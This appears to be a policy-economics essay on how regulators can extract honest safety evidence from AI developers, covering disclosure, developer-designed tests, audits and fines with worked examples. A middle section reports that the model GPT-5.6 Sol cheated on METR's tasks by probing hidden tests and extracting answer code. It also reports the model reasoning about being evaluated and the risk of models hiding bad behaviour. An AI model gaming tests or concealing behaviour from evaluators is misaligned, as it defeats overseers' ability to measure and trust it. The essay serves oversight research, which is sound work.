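A standard form doesn't guarantee useful answers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form that vendors fill in for public bodies buying AI systems. Vendors' answers often didn't allow anyone to evaluate the product, and the paper advises local governments not to rely on the form for rigorous technical evaluation. The disclosures were voluntary and the questions open-ended, so a vendor could answer every question without revealing much. To expose gaps, a form needs questions narrow enough to make a missing answer obvious, and the regulator needs the power to send the form back.

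Making developers pay for concealment can backfire. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a 2017 result by Dye in which higher damages for hiding information lead sellers to disclose less. The damages act as insurance, so buyers will pay more for something sold without disclosure, which makes withholding information more attractive to sellers. A regulator that counted on the courts to compensate victims might become lenient in a similar way. The paper also describes a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which reputation encourages disclosure, and firms with the very worst news disclose it.

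### How people read a partial label

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple model of buyers in an AI market and compares its predictions with the choices of 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions about skin images that might show cancer, loan applications, and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, they could use their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones, known as lemons, 15 percent. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the participant's group.

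Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw a label giving each system's accuracy in tests. The label was only partly informative, because a third of the lemons also scored well. Those lemons had poor training data, which only one group, the one with nine lemons, could see. With six lemons in ten, a high accuracy score raised the chance that a system was good from 0.4 to 0.67. A correct decision paid 30 coins, and the model predicted that, compared with deciding alone, delegating would lose an average of 3 coins per decision without the label and gain 3 with it.

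The accuracy label raised earnings over ten decisions by about 36 coins when there were three lemons and 24 when there were six. With nine lemons, the gain was 8 coins, too small to distinguish from chance. Participants delegated about as often as before, but they chose better systems. Those who saw everything earned 91 coins more than those in the same market who saw nothing. These fully informed participants delegated only 58 percent of their decisions, although they could identify a system that was right 90 percent of the time.

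This experiment tests whether readers draw the right conclusions, which is an assumption behind unravelling. It doesn't test unravelling itself, because the sellers didn't control what the labels revealed. Participants without labels overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback barely corrected these errors. A regulator would have more time per decision than the participants did, but it would get much less feedback about whether developers who stayed silent had been hiding something.

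The market with three lemons has the same mix as the running example. If the regulator required a test that every safe run and a third of the dangerous ones passed, 80 applicants in 100 would pass, and 70 of them would be safe. The regulator would approve all 80 and earn 3 per application, compared with 0 from unsupported claims and 4 from full review.

### Choosing not to find out

A developer that must report what it knows can avoid reporting bad test results by not running the tests. In 1985 Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed that, for this reason, requiring sellers to disclose test results can leave buyers less informed than if there were no such requirement.

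Suppose the developer doesn't know whether its run is safe or dangerous, but can find out for certain with a test that costs it 1. The regulator again permits a larger scale the more confident it is that the run is safe. The developer gets 100 if the regulator is sure the run is safe, 70 if the regulator thinks it safe with probability 0.7, and 0 if the regulator is sure it is dangerous.

Without a duty to disclose, the regulator can't believe a developer that claims not to have tested. If it did, and gave that developer a payoff of 70, the developer would do better by testing in secret. It would disclose a good result and receive 100, or hide a bad one and still receive 70, for an average of 91, or 90 after the cost of the test. The regulator therefore treats silence as a failed test, so every developer tests, and those whose systems are safe disclose the results to prove it.

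Now suppose developers must disclose their test results, and the regulator always catches one that hides a result. A developer that reports nothing has not tested, so the regulator allows it 70. Testing would bring 100 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, an average of 69 after the cost. That is less than 70, so the developer doesn't test, and nobody learns which runs are dangerous.

When the regulator can only approve or refuse, the outcome depends on how it treats an untested run. In the running example it refuses untested runs, so developers have a reason to test whether or not they have a duty to hand over the evidence. In the safer population it approves them, so a developer that tests and has to report the result takes a one-in-ten chance of losing an approval it was otherwise sure to get, and it prefers not to test. The duty would raise the regulator's payoff from 5 to 7 if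 developers kept testing, but because they stop, the payoff remains 5.

Steven Shavell added in 1994 that discouraging tests isn't always bad, because sellers who are allowed to hide bad results can spend too much on testing. This argument is weaker for AI safety, where a test can prevent harm as well as help the developer win approval.

A regulator can address this by requiring testing too, but only if it can observe whether the developer tested. An engineer can spend an afternoon asking a model dangerous questions and leave little trace. If the answers are alarming, the company can delay the official test or narrow its scope. Carpenter and Ezell point out that developers may not document some of their internal testing, and the regulator can't demand a record that nobody kept. It can more easily enforce a list of named tests, since a missing result is itself a breach, but it can't easily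 detect that a developer chose not to investigate a danger that wasn't on the list.

Developers can also choose to learn little. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) extends Dye's model by letting the sender decide what evidence to gather, where more precise evidence costs more. The sender never acquires more than two pieces of evidence. A developer that pays for its own tests might likewise settle for a crude test unless the regulator specifies how thorough it must be.

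### Confidentiality as a reason for silence

Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence. Test reports can reveal trade secrets, such as how the company prepares its data. A description of a model's safeguards can help people get around them, and a full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen might serve as instructions. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) argues that commercially sensitive information leads managers to disclose selectively even when they could prove what they say.

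Such reasons make silence weaker evidence of danger only if enough safe developers share them. At a threshold of 0.8, the regulator approves silent applicants only if more than four of them are safe for every dangerous one. Suppose that every developer has conclusive evidence but may withhold it by claiming confidentiality. In the safer population, all ten dangerous developers would make the claim, and the regulator would approve them if more than 40 of the 90 safe developers made it too. In the running example, the 30 dangerous developers would be approved only if more than 120 safe ones also made the claim. There are only 70, so the regulator should refuse everyone who withholds evidence, however good the reason.

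This would be hard on safe developers with real secrets, but most of these reasons for secrecy apply to publication and much less to a confidential filing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy, apparently an earlier version of Anthropic's, that committed the company to publishing summaries without sensitive details and, separately, to sharing results with government bodies. A company that leaves something out of a public report therefore hasn't necessarily hidden it from its regulator. Confidential filing still carries some risk for the developer, because an agency's files can leak and its staff may later work for a competitor.

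Another safeguard is to let someone other than the developer decide what to leave out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which outside evaluators examine a developer from within and control the report, while the developer has a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions. An evaluator who has read the omitted passage can tell the regulator whether it changes the conclusion. This partly restores the premise Milgrom needed, because someone other than the developer can confirm that the report leaves out nothing important.

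A regulator can learn something from the reason a developer gives for withholding results. Safe and dangerous developers are about equally likely to have trade secrets, so the regulator learns little about the run when a developer cites them. But a developer whose model was no help with pathogens has few hazardous results to protect, apart from the test questions themselves. If a developer tells a regulator with secure facilities that its biology results are too dangerous to hand over, it comes close to admitting that its model can help with pathogens.

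## Tests that the developer designs, stops and selects

A developer that reports every result truthfully can still get dangerous runs approved if it chooses the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow calculated how much someone can gain this way in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, a prosecutor designs an investigation and must report its full outcome to a judge. Thirty defendants in 100 are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A fully accurate investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead chooses one that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge convicts all 60 incriminated defendants, because half of them are guilty. She knows why the prosecutor chose this design, but she couldn't do better by acquitting them.

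### A test that passes too easily

In the running example, the developer knows whether its run is safe. Suppose for now that it doesn't know, but can commission one test, perhaps on a smaller trial model. The regulator sees which test the developer chose and the result.

A perfect test would win approval for 70 runs in 100. The developer would prefer a test that also passes some of the dangerous ones. If the test passes every safe run and a share *x* of the dangerous runs, the probability that a run is safe after a pass is

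70/(70 + 30*x*).

The regulator approves as long as this is at least 0.8, so *x* can be as high as 0.583. (At exactly 0.8 the regulator doesn't mind either way, but the developer could make the test slightly stricter to be sure of approval.)

| Test | Runs approved per 100 | Dangerous runs among them | Regulator's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrongly passes 58.3% of dangerous runs | 87.5 | 17.5 | 0 |
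| Wrongly passes 10% of dangerous runs | 73 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Never wrong | 70 | 0 | 7 |

The developer's preferred test identifies 12.5 dangerous runs with certainty. But the developer has loosened the test so far that the regulator loses 700 from approving other dangerous runs, which cancels the 700 it gains from approving safe ones. The regulator therefore does no better than it would with no test.

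A more cautious regulator gets a better test but no better payoff. If a dangerous run did harm of 400 instead of 40, the developer would have to choose a test that wrongly passed only 5.8 percent of dangerous runs. The regulator would then approve 1.75 dangerous runs in every 100 applications, and their total harm would again be 700.

If the developer knows its type, its choice of test can reveal it. A safe developer loses nothing by taking a perfect test, so the regulator could treat a request for an easier one as a sign of danger, and every safe developer would then take the perfect test. If the regulator didn't draw this conclusion, every developer would take the easier test, and that outcome is also stable. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) describes earlier work by Hedlund on tests that cost nothing, in which the choice of test reveals what the sender knows and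 the receiver is better informed as a result.

### When the developer can hide results

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal the result. This commitment helps the developer, which got no approvals with cheap talk. When the developer must report failures, the regulator can believe reported passes, and approvals rise to 87.5 in 100.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that nothing changes if the developer may withhold a result, provided that it can't fake one and the regulator knows which test it chose. The regulator then treats a missing result as a fail, as in unravelling.

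But a regulator often doesn't know how many tests the developer ran. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that commits to one public test, and can then run more in private and show only the results it likes. In the running example, the private tests needn't make any difference. A developer that passes the loose test already has its approval, and one that fails has a system that is certainly dangerous, so no further evidence could help it. Dai and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the prosecutor.

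Secret tests matter more when the regulator can grant a limited approval as well as a full one. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) uses the example of a professor who wants a raise, which might be small or large, and the same numbers can be applied to a developer that wants a licence. Suppose one run in five is safe. The regulator grants a limited licence if it thinks the probability of safety is at least 0.4, and a full licence if it thinks the probability is at least 0.8. The developer values the limited licence at 1 and the full one at 1.2.

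If the regulator could watch all the testing, the developer would choose a test that passed every safe run and three in eight of the dangerous ones. Out of 100 runs, 20 of them safe, 50 would pass and get a limited licence. But if the developer could keep testing in private, it would follow each pass with a second test that showed for certain whether the run was safe. It would show a good result to get the full licence and hide a bad one to keep the limited licence. The regulator would soon realise that a developer showing only the first pass had probably failed the second test, and would stop granting licences on that basis.

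To be believed, the developer has to start with a test strict enough to earn the full licence immediately, so that it has no reason to continue testing. Such a test can pass only one in 16 dangerous runs. Of every 100 runs, 25 then get a licence, and 20 of those are safe. The developer's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The regulator, which only broke even before, gains in this case because it suspects the developer of hiding something.

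This doesn't hold in every model. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, find that a sender that tests in secret can often do as well as one bound to reveal everything, by repeating a test as many times as it can and showing only the best result. In their main result, the receiver can dismiss even conclusive proof if it didn't expect it, which discourages the sender from running a decisive second test. Dai and colleagues assume the receiver always accepts conclusive proof. In their model, the sender must do worse than one bound to reveal everything if it could improve on an intermediate outcome by proving the good state and the receiver is unsure enough about how many tests the sender can run. A real regulator would hardly ignore conclusive proof of safety, so Dai and colleagues' assumption seems better for licensing.

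### Stopping at a good moment

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant that gathers all its evidence in public, a little at a time and at its own expense, and chooses when to apply for approval. The paper applies the model mainly to drug trials.

In the running example, the regulator's estimate of safety starts at 0.7 and moves up or down with each result. The developer applies as soon as the estimate reaches 0.8. If testing is free and it is in no hurry, it continues after bad news until the estimate either recovers or sinks to 0. A sensible estimate can't be expected to rise or fall on average, because the regulator would already have adjusted it. So if a share *q* of runs reaches 0.8,

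0.8*q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 0.7, which gives *q* = 0.875.

The developer again gets 87.5 approvals in 100 and the regulator's payoff is 0, although the regulator has seen every result and no single test was badly designed. Henry and Ottaviani prove that as the cost of research and the loss from waiting shrink to zero, their model approaches Kamenica and Gentzkow's solution.

When tests cost money, the developer gives up sooner. If it stops when the estimate falls to 0.2, then 83.3 runs in 100 reach 0.8, and the 16.7 that it abandons include about 3.3 runs on safe systems. The regulator's payoff is still 0, because it approves at 0.8, where approval is worth nothing to it.

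The regulator would do better to insist on more evidence. If testing were free and the regulator required an estimate of *S*, its average payoff would be

(0.7/*S*)(50*S* − 40) = 35 − 28/*S*.

This is 3.9 at a standard of 0.9, 5.5 at 0.95 and 7 at certainty. But a developer that has reached 0.8 can announce that it won't test further. The regulator then has to decide on the evidence it has, and no longer has a reason to refuse. Henry and Ottaviani call this informer authority, in which the applicant can apply only once and the regulator can't announce a standard in advance.

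Henry and Ottaviani compare this arrangement with two others. If the regulator can send an applicant away to do more research, it demands more than 0.8. If it can also commit to a standard before research begins, it chooses one lower than it would demand case by case, though still above 0.8, because the applicant pays for the research and a high standard makes it give up early. For example, suppose that a standard of 0.95 made the developer quit once the estimate fell to 0.6, while a standard of 0.9 kept it testing down to 0.4. The regulator would approve about 29 runs in 100 under the higher standard, for a payoff of 2.1, and 60 under the lower one, for a payoff of 3.0. The applicant also prefers the lower standard, so both sides gain from the commitment. Henry and Ottaviani compare this with US drug regulation after 1962, when Congress gave the FDA more control over how firms test new drugs.

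When research is free and delay does no harm, a standard set in advance leads to full information and no errors. Henry and Ottaviani find that when research costs or impatience are high enough, society can do better by leaving the applicant in charge, because the applicant then does more research after bad news and gets good products approved sooner. They count the applicant's profit as a gain to society. The argument seems weaker for AI because a developer can probably repeat an automated test much more cheaply than a drug firm can repeat a trial.

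### The best of several results

A developer can also run the same test on several versions of its model and report the best result. Suppose that a test passes every safe model but also wrongly passes a dangerous one 10 percent of the time. If the developer tests five versions and the results are independent, the probability that at least one dangerous version passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. The same test gets less and less reliable as the number of attempts grows:

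| Versions tested | Dangerous developers with a pass to report | Probability of safety after a reported pass | Regulator's payoff if it approves all reported passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.96 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.85 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 61% | 0.79 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.73 | −3.5 |

A regulator that thinks the developer ran only one test will put the probability of safety at 0.96 in every row. If it knows how many versions the developer tried, it can correct for this, and from nine versions onwards it should refuse everyone. Safe developers would then want a stricter test. For example, if the regulator assumes that every developer makes five attempts, a reported pass implies at least a 0.8 probability of safety only if the test wrongly passes no more than about 16 percent of dangerous models on each attempt. This is the logic of Arieli and Stewart's result, in which each pass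 has to be stronger evidence because the receiver allows for hidden failures. The regulator's payoff is still 0 if the developer chooses a test that only just meets the 16 percent limit.

The same five runs would be excellent evidence if the developer reported all of them and the model passed each one. A dangerous model would do that only once in 100,000 times, again assuming independent results. Versions of one model usually share most of their faults, so reporting only the best run misleads less, and reporting all five proves less, than these calculations suggest. Developers can also have honest reasons to repeat a test. If a test failed safe models one time in ten, a developer allowed only one attempt would sometimes be denied an approval it deserved.

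### Choices inside an AI assessment

A low score on a test for dangerous abilities usually reassures the regulator, but testers can get one by not trying very hard, for example by giving the model few attempts, poor tools or an unhelpful prompt. A developer can stop improving the test set-up when it is convenient, while the score is still low. Its report may look much like that of a developer that kept improving the set-up until the score became worrying, and so learned what its model can do.

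The developer also chooses which version to test. It can pick from many training checkpoints and test a model with or without the safeguards that customers will get. It can retrain a model that fails and test it again, which selects for models that pass whether or not they are safe.

An evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on scoring. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the model's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. On METR's standard set-up, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested, at least as far as METR could detect. In some cases it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the task's hidden tests were, and in another it extracted source code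 that gave away the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the lowest figure roughly level with that of Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest at nearly seven working weeks. Leaving out the cheating was not a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

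There is a case for each treatment. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task as set, but finding a way around the rules of a test is also an ability, and a regulator worried about sabotage might care about it more than about ordinary programming. Suppose a law required extra review for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. A developer would avoid the review if it reported only the first figure, but not if it reported either of the others. If it were advertising the model to programmers, it might prefer the highest figure.

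METR published all three results and said that it didn't consider any of them robust, so the case is evidence of how much room there is for choice and not of misconduct. METR also suspects that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. That would give whoever writes the instructions another way to influence the score, perhaps without meaning to. In the end, METR judged that the model was not far beyond other leading systems, and it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend. (OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

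### Registration, full reporting and tests set by the regulator

Major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling any patients. Kamenica and Gentzkow give this as a case where their commitment assumption is realistic. An AI developer could register the test, the model version, the number of attempts, the treatment of cheating and the pass mark before it starts. The regulator would then notice if a result was missing, and the developer couldn't pick the most convenient scoring rule afterwards.

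Registration doesn't make the test stricter, however. A developer could openly register the test that wrongly passes 58.3 percent of dangerous runs, and the regulator would be back to a payoff of 0. In the example with two kinds of licence, registration that ended secret testing would let the developer return from the strict test to the loose one. So a regulator that introduces registration should also be able to reject a proposed test.

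Because informal testing leaves little trace, AI developers can also try a test first and register it only if they expect to pass. A drug firm can't easily do this, because it would have to run a whole trial on patients in secret. Registered tests also sometimes go unreported. Dai and colleagues cite a study by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, which found that only 40.9 percent of drug trials legally required to report results in 2018 and 2019 met the one-year deadline.

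A duty to report every run, including informal ones, would deal with best-of-several reporting if developers obeyed it. It wouldn't prevent a developer from stopping tests when the results look good, since Henry and Ottaviani's applicant already reports everything. To prevent that, the regulator has to fix the amount of testing in advance or demand more than the minimum evidence. It also has to know how many runs there were. It could require developers to run official tests on a system that logs each attempt, but the log wouldn't record tests on copies of the model elsewhere.

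The regulator has most to gain from setting tests itself. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials* (2021) analyses trials with several phases, where some tests are fixed and the sender designs the rest. In an extended version, the receiver first chooses some of the fixed tests. Suppose the regulator requires a test that passes 90 percent of safe runs and 20 percent of dangerous ones. Of 100 runs, 63 safe and 6 dangerous ones pass, and approving them earns the regulator 3.9 per application. The 31 that fail include 7 safe ones, so the developer designs a follow-up test for this group. Its best choice passes all 7 safe runs and 1.75 of the dangerous ones, so exactly 80 percent of the runs that pass are safe. The developer gets 8.75 more approvals, while the regulator gains nothing from them and keeps its 3.9. The regulator can always ignore the follow-up, so no test the developer adds can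 make it worse off.

A regulator that controls the pass mark can also set it so that applying isn't worthwhile for developers who expect to fail. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for drug trials. But the regulator needs the expertise to design good tests, and it can't test for a danger that nobody has thought of. A developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them safely without removing the underlying ability. Even if the developer doesn't know them, the model may work out that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and warned that further training might teach models to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. METR doesn't think a conventional test before release can rule this out, because checking would require deep access to the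 developer's internal systems.

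## Audits, penalties and promises the regulator can keep

A regulator that can't review every application can audit some of them after the developers have reported, and fine any developers it catches lying. These audits and fines can make developers truthful even in reports that nobody checks.

In the running example, suppose that developers make unsupported claims, as they did under cheap talk. The regulator now audits a share *a* of the claims of safety, picked at random, and approves the rest. An audit always finds the truth. If it exposes a lie, the developer loses the approval and pays a fine of 400. A dangerous developer that claims to be safe can therefore expect

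100(1 − *a*) − 400*a* = 100 − 500*a*.

It would get 0 by admitting the danger, so lying pays only if *a* is below 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2.

If the regulator commits to auditing 20 percent of the claims, the 30 dangerous developers in every 100 gain nothing by lying. A slightly higher rate would make lying a clear loss, so we can assume they tell the truth. The regulator then receives 70 claims of safety, all true. It audits 14 at a cost of 3 each and approves the other 56 without an audit. Its payoff is (700 − 42)/100 = 6.58 per application, compared with 4 if it reviewed every application and 7 if it had full information.

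Economists call this costly verification, and *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) credits Robert Townsend with starting the literature in 1979. Checks can work even without fines. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies someone who has one object to give away, can check any claim at a cost, and can't charge anybody. The best rule names a favoured claimant and a threshold in advance. If nobody else claims a value above the threshold, the favoured claimant gets the object unchecked. Otherwise, the giver checks whoever makes the highest claim and hands over the object only if that claim is true.

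Under this rule, the regulator checks a claim only if it would change the default outcome. The default in the running example is refusal, so a regulator that imposes no fines would check all 70 claims of safety and leave the 30 admissions of danger unchecked. Its payoff would be 4.9, which is 0.9 more than if it reviewed everything, because it skips 30 reviews.

### Why the regulator would like to stop

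Once developers are honest, every audit costs 3 and finds nothing. A regulator that was free to change its mind would therefore stop auditing, and dangerous developers would start lying again once they noticed. But if they all lied, the regulator would want to resume its audits. In the only equilibrium, some dangerous developers lie and the regulator audits some claims.

For the regulator to audit some claims and not others, it must be indifferent between the two. An audit costs 3 and saves 40 if the claim is false, so 7.5 percent of the claims must be false. If a share *y* of the dangerous developers lie, then

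30*y*/(70 + 30*y*) = 0.075, which gives *y* ≈ 0.19.

The dangerous developers must be indifferent too, so the audit rate is again 20 percent. Out of 100 applications, about 76 contain a safety claim, and 5.7 of those claims are false. Audits catch 1.1 of these, and the regulator approves the other 4.5. The regulator's payoff is 4.73.

| Policy | Reviews per 100 applications | Dangerous runs approved | Regulator's average payoff |
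| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Review every application | 100 | 0 | 4 |
| Check every claim of safety, no fines | 70 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Audit 20% of claims, fine of 400, with commitment | 14 | 0 | 6.58 |
| Audit 20% of claims, fine of 400, without commitment | 15 | 4.5 | 4.73 |

The audit rate is the same in the last two rows, so the whole difference comes from what developers do. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, found the same pattern in a game where an inspector with a limited number of inspections watches someone tempted to break the rules. If the inspector commits to the random schedule it would have used anyway, that person obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain, instead of breaking them some of the time. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership, because the inspector moves first by announcing a strategy and sticking to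 it.

A bigger fine doesn't help a regulator that can't commit. If the fine rose to 900, the audit rate would fall to 10 percent, but 19 percent of dangerous developers would still lie, because that share depends only on what an audit costs and what it saves. The regulator's payoff would stay at 4.73, and the number of dangerous runs that get through would rise slightly. Cheaper audits would help. If an audit cost 1 instead of 3, only 6 percent of dangerous developers would lie and the regulator's payoff would be 6.28. A regulator that can commit gains from both changes, though the higher fine would raise its payoff only from 6.58 to 6.79.

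In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the setting they study, an auditor of AI companies always does better by announcing in advance how many tests it will run. In that setting, people ask a company to remove their data's influence from a trained model, and the more thoroughly the company does so, the less accurate the model becomes. The auditor chooses the number of tests and fines the company if it fails any of them.

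However, commitment can make the company comply less. If the auditor cares enough about its revenue from fines, net of costs, it will commit to fewer tests and accept more violations. Commitment helps the auditor get what it wants, which may differ from what the public wants. That's one reason the running example leaves fines out of the regulator's payoff.

### What can hold a regulator to its promise

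A statute could fix the share of claims that the regulator must audit and set aside a budget that can be spent only on those audits. The regulator should select the claims at random, because a developer that knew its claim wouldn't be audited could lie safely, and officials who decide which claims to audit may go easy on companies they know.

When there are few applicants, it matters how the regulator draws audits. Suppose the law requires one audit for every five applications and the regulator uses it on the first. The next four developers know that nobody will audit them. Von Stengel's result has the same limit, since the inspected party obeys only while inspections remain. Each application should therefore have an independent one-in-five chance of an audit, even if this means several audits in some years and none in others.

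A separate inspectorate can also help if its aims differ from the regulator's. Suppose it kept the fines and cared about nothing else. It would want to audit whenever more than 0.75 percent of claims (3/400) were false. In equilibrium, fewer than 2 percent of dangerous developers would lie, and the public's payoff after paying for the audits would be about 6.4, nearly as good as under full commitment. But an inspectorate funded by fines needs some developers to lie, and if too few do, it has a reason to find fault with honest reports.

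A regulator may also keep its promise to audit because it wants to protect its reputation. If it receives 100 applications a year, stopping the audits leaves it 42 better off at first, but 185 worse off in every later year once developers catch on. Even a fairly short-sighted regulator should therefore continue. This assumes that developers can tell whether it has stopped. With ten applications a year, only about seven would include a claim of safety, and a regulator that audited each claim with a 20 percent chance would carry out no audits in about one year out of five, so a year without audits is weak evidence that it has stopped. The regulator could remove the doubt by publishing its random draws.

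The developer must also believe that the regulator will collect the fine, which it may doubt if it is a major employer or supplies the armed forces. And the regulator must treat honest developers as it promised. If it responded to an admission of danger by investigating the company's earlier models, and this cost the company 50, the payoff from honesty would fall from 0 to −50. The regulator would then have to audit 30 percent of claims to stop developers lying.

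### Fines that a firm cannot pay

A fine of 400 is four times the value of the approval. For a model worth $10 billion to its developer, that would be $40 billion, which few companies could pay. If the most the regulator can collect is *W*, it has to audit a share 100/(100 + *W*) of the claims:

| Largest fine it can collect | Audit rate needed | Regulator's payoff with commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
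| 400 | 20% | 6.58 |
| 100 | 50% | 5.95 |
| 25 | 80% | 5.32 |
| 0 | 100% | 4.9 |

A legal cap on fines has the same effect as a firm being unable to pay more. Still, the regulator does better in every row of the table than it would by reviewing all applications, because when it catches a lie it can refuse approval, even to a firm with no money to pay a fine.

The regulator loses this advantage if it audits after approval. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, point out that an audit before the decision can take away everything a liar hoped to gain, while a later audit leaves the liar with what it has already received. In the running example, a liar caught after approval would pay the fine but keep the 100. With a fine of 400, the regulator would have to audit 25 percent of approved runs instead of 20 to deter lying. With a fine below 100, lying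 would be profitable even if the regulator audited every approved run.

*Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) studies this weaker position, in which several people compete for a prize and a winner who lied faces only a limited penalty. With many competitors, the best rule draws the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold and some people below it. Giving weaker candidates a chance makes them less tempted to lie. A regulator could likewise approve a few developers that admit to danger, but in the running example, approving 1 percent of them would lose 0.12 per application and save only 0.004 in audits.

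When a fine is too small to deter lying, a regulator can make up the difference by threatening to withhold future approvals. The planner in Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet's model can neither charge money nor take back what it has given, and can punish liars only through what they receive in later rounds. It needs very few audits, and their number grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In the running example, an application is worth 70 on average to an honest developer that doesn't yet know whether its next run will be safe. A liar barred from five applications would therefore lose about 350, almost as much as the fine.

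The threat of a ban works less well on a company that may soon go bankrupt or that thinks its next model will put it permanently ahead. The regulator also has a reason to lift the ban early, because it loses the benefit of the safe runs the company would have proposed.

### Audits that make mistakes

The figures so far assume that audits always find the truth. If an audit exposes only a share *d* of the lies, the regulator has to audit 0.2/*d* of the claims to deter lying. When audits expose half the lies, the regulator has to audit 40 percent of the claims, and its payoff falls from 6.58 to 6.16. When they expose one in five, it has to audit every claim, and its payoff falls to 4.9. If they expose fewer than that, a fine of 400 doesn't deter lying even when the regulator audits every claim, so it goes back to refusing all applications and its payoff is 0.

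An auditor that catches only one in five dangerous models can still make developers disclose which models are dangerous, as long as they believe the detection rate and can pay the fine of 400. The auditor's test would be no use for deciding which models are safe, because it misses 80 percent of the dangerous ones.

Lin and colleagues assume that an auditor's tests are independent, but acknowledge that tests on the same AI model may share errors. Repeating a test may therefore raise the detection rate less than this assumption implies. In their model, auditors also detect serious violations more easily than slight ones, so a developer that slightly understates its risk may be less likely to be caught than one that denies it completely. An example with only two types can't show this difference.

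Audits can also penalize honest developers by mistake. Suppose that an audit wrongly finds 5 percent of safe runs to be dangerous. At an audit rate of 20 percent, one safe developer in 100 would lose its approval and pay the fine, a total loss of 500, so each expects to lose 5. The regulator could raise the fine to 9,900 and audit only 1 percent of claims. Each safe developer would still expect to lose 5, but one in 2,000 would lose 10,000. A court seems very unlikely to enforce such a fine based on a test with known errors, so combining very large fines with very rare audits is probably not a realistic way to save money.

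Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, studied inspections that sometimes raise false alarms. They assumed that the inspector announces its procedure in advance, and found that under reasonable conditions the inspected party obeys the rules. Inspections that raise false alarms can therefore still deter violations, though they place a greater burden on the innocent.

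Before training, a false report may also be an honest mistake. In the earlier example of forecasts that were right 90 percent of the time, 3 of the 66 favourable forecasts concerned dangerous runs, and nobody had lied. A regulator that fined developers for being wrong would also punish the developers behind these three. It would do better to audit what the developer knew by comparing its application with internal forecasts, results from smaller models and messages between staff, all of which exist before the run starts. But a company that expects such an audit has a reason to write less down.

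### Who pays the auditor

Many proposals leave audits to private firms, which may have more expertise than the regulator but also have their own interests. An auditor hired by the developer may lose the next contract if it writes a harsh report. And once an auditor discovers a lie, its silence is worth 500 to the developer, which would keep the 100 from approval and avoid the fine of 400. A higher fine therefore discourages developers from lying but gives those that do lie more reason to influence the auditor.

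Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, modelled how governments might pay auditors. Their main simulations have 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Auditors can invest in good methods, which detect unsafe conduct 60 percent of the time, or save the expense and detect nothing. Good methods cost auditors 1 unit more than they bring in. The government can't tell which auditors use good methods, but companies know which kind they have before deciding how safe to be. Over time, both groups copy whichever of their peers earn the most.

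One of the two schemes Bova et al. compare is a bounty that pays the auditor 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. The government pays only for results, but companies that see a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody and loses 1, while a bad auditor breaks even. Auditors therefore learn not to invest in quality, and companies go back to cutting corners.

The alternative is to pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if it misses unsafe conduct that it should have found. When companies behave safely only under a good auditor, that auditor earns 0.2, while a bad auditor loses its payment and ends up with nothing. Many auditors therefore invest, and companies behave more safely. The improvement isn't permanent, because if companies become safe whoever audits them, a bad auditor keeps the full 1.2 and does better than a good one. Some auditors then stop investing, for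 the same reason that the regulator was tempted to stop its own audits, and unsafe conduct can return.

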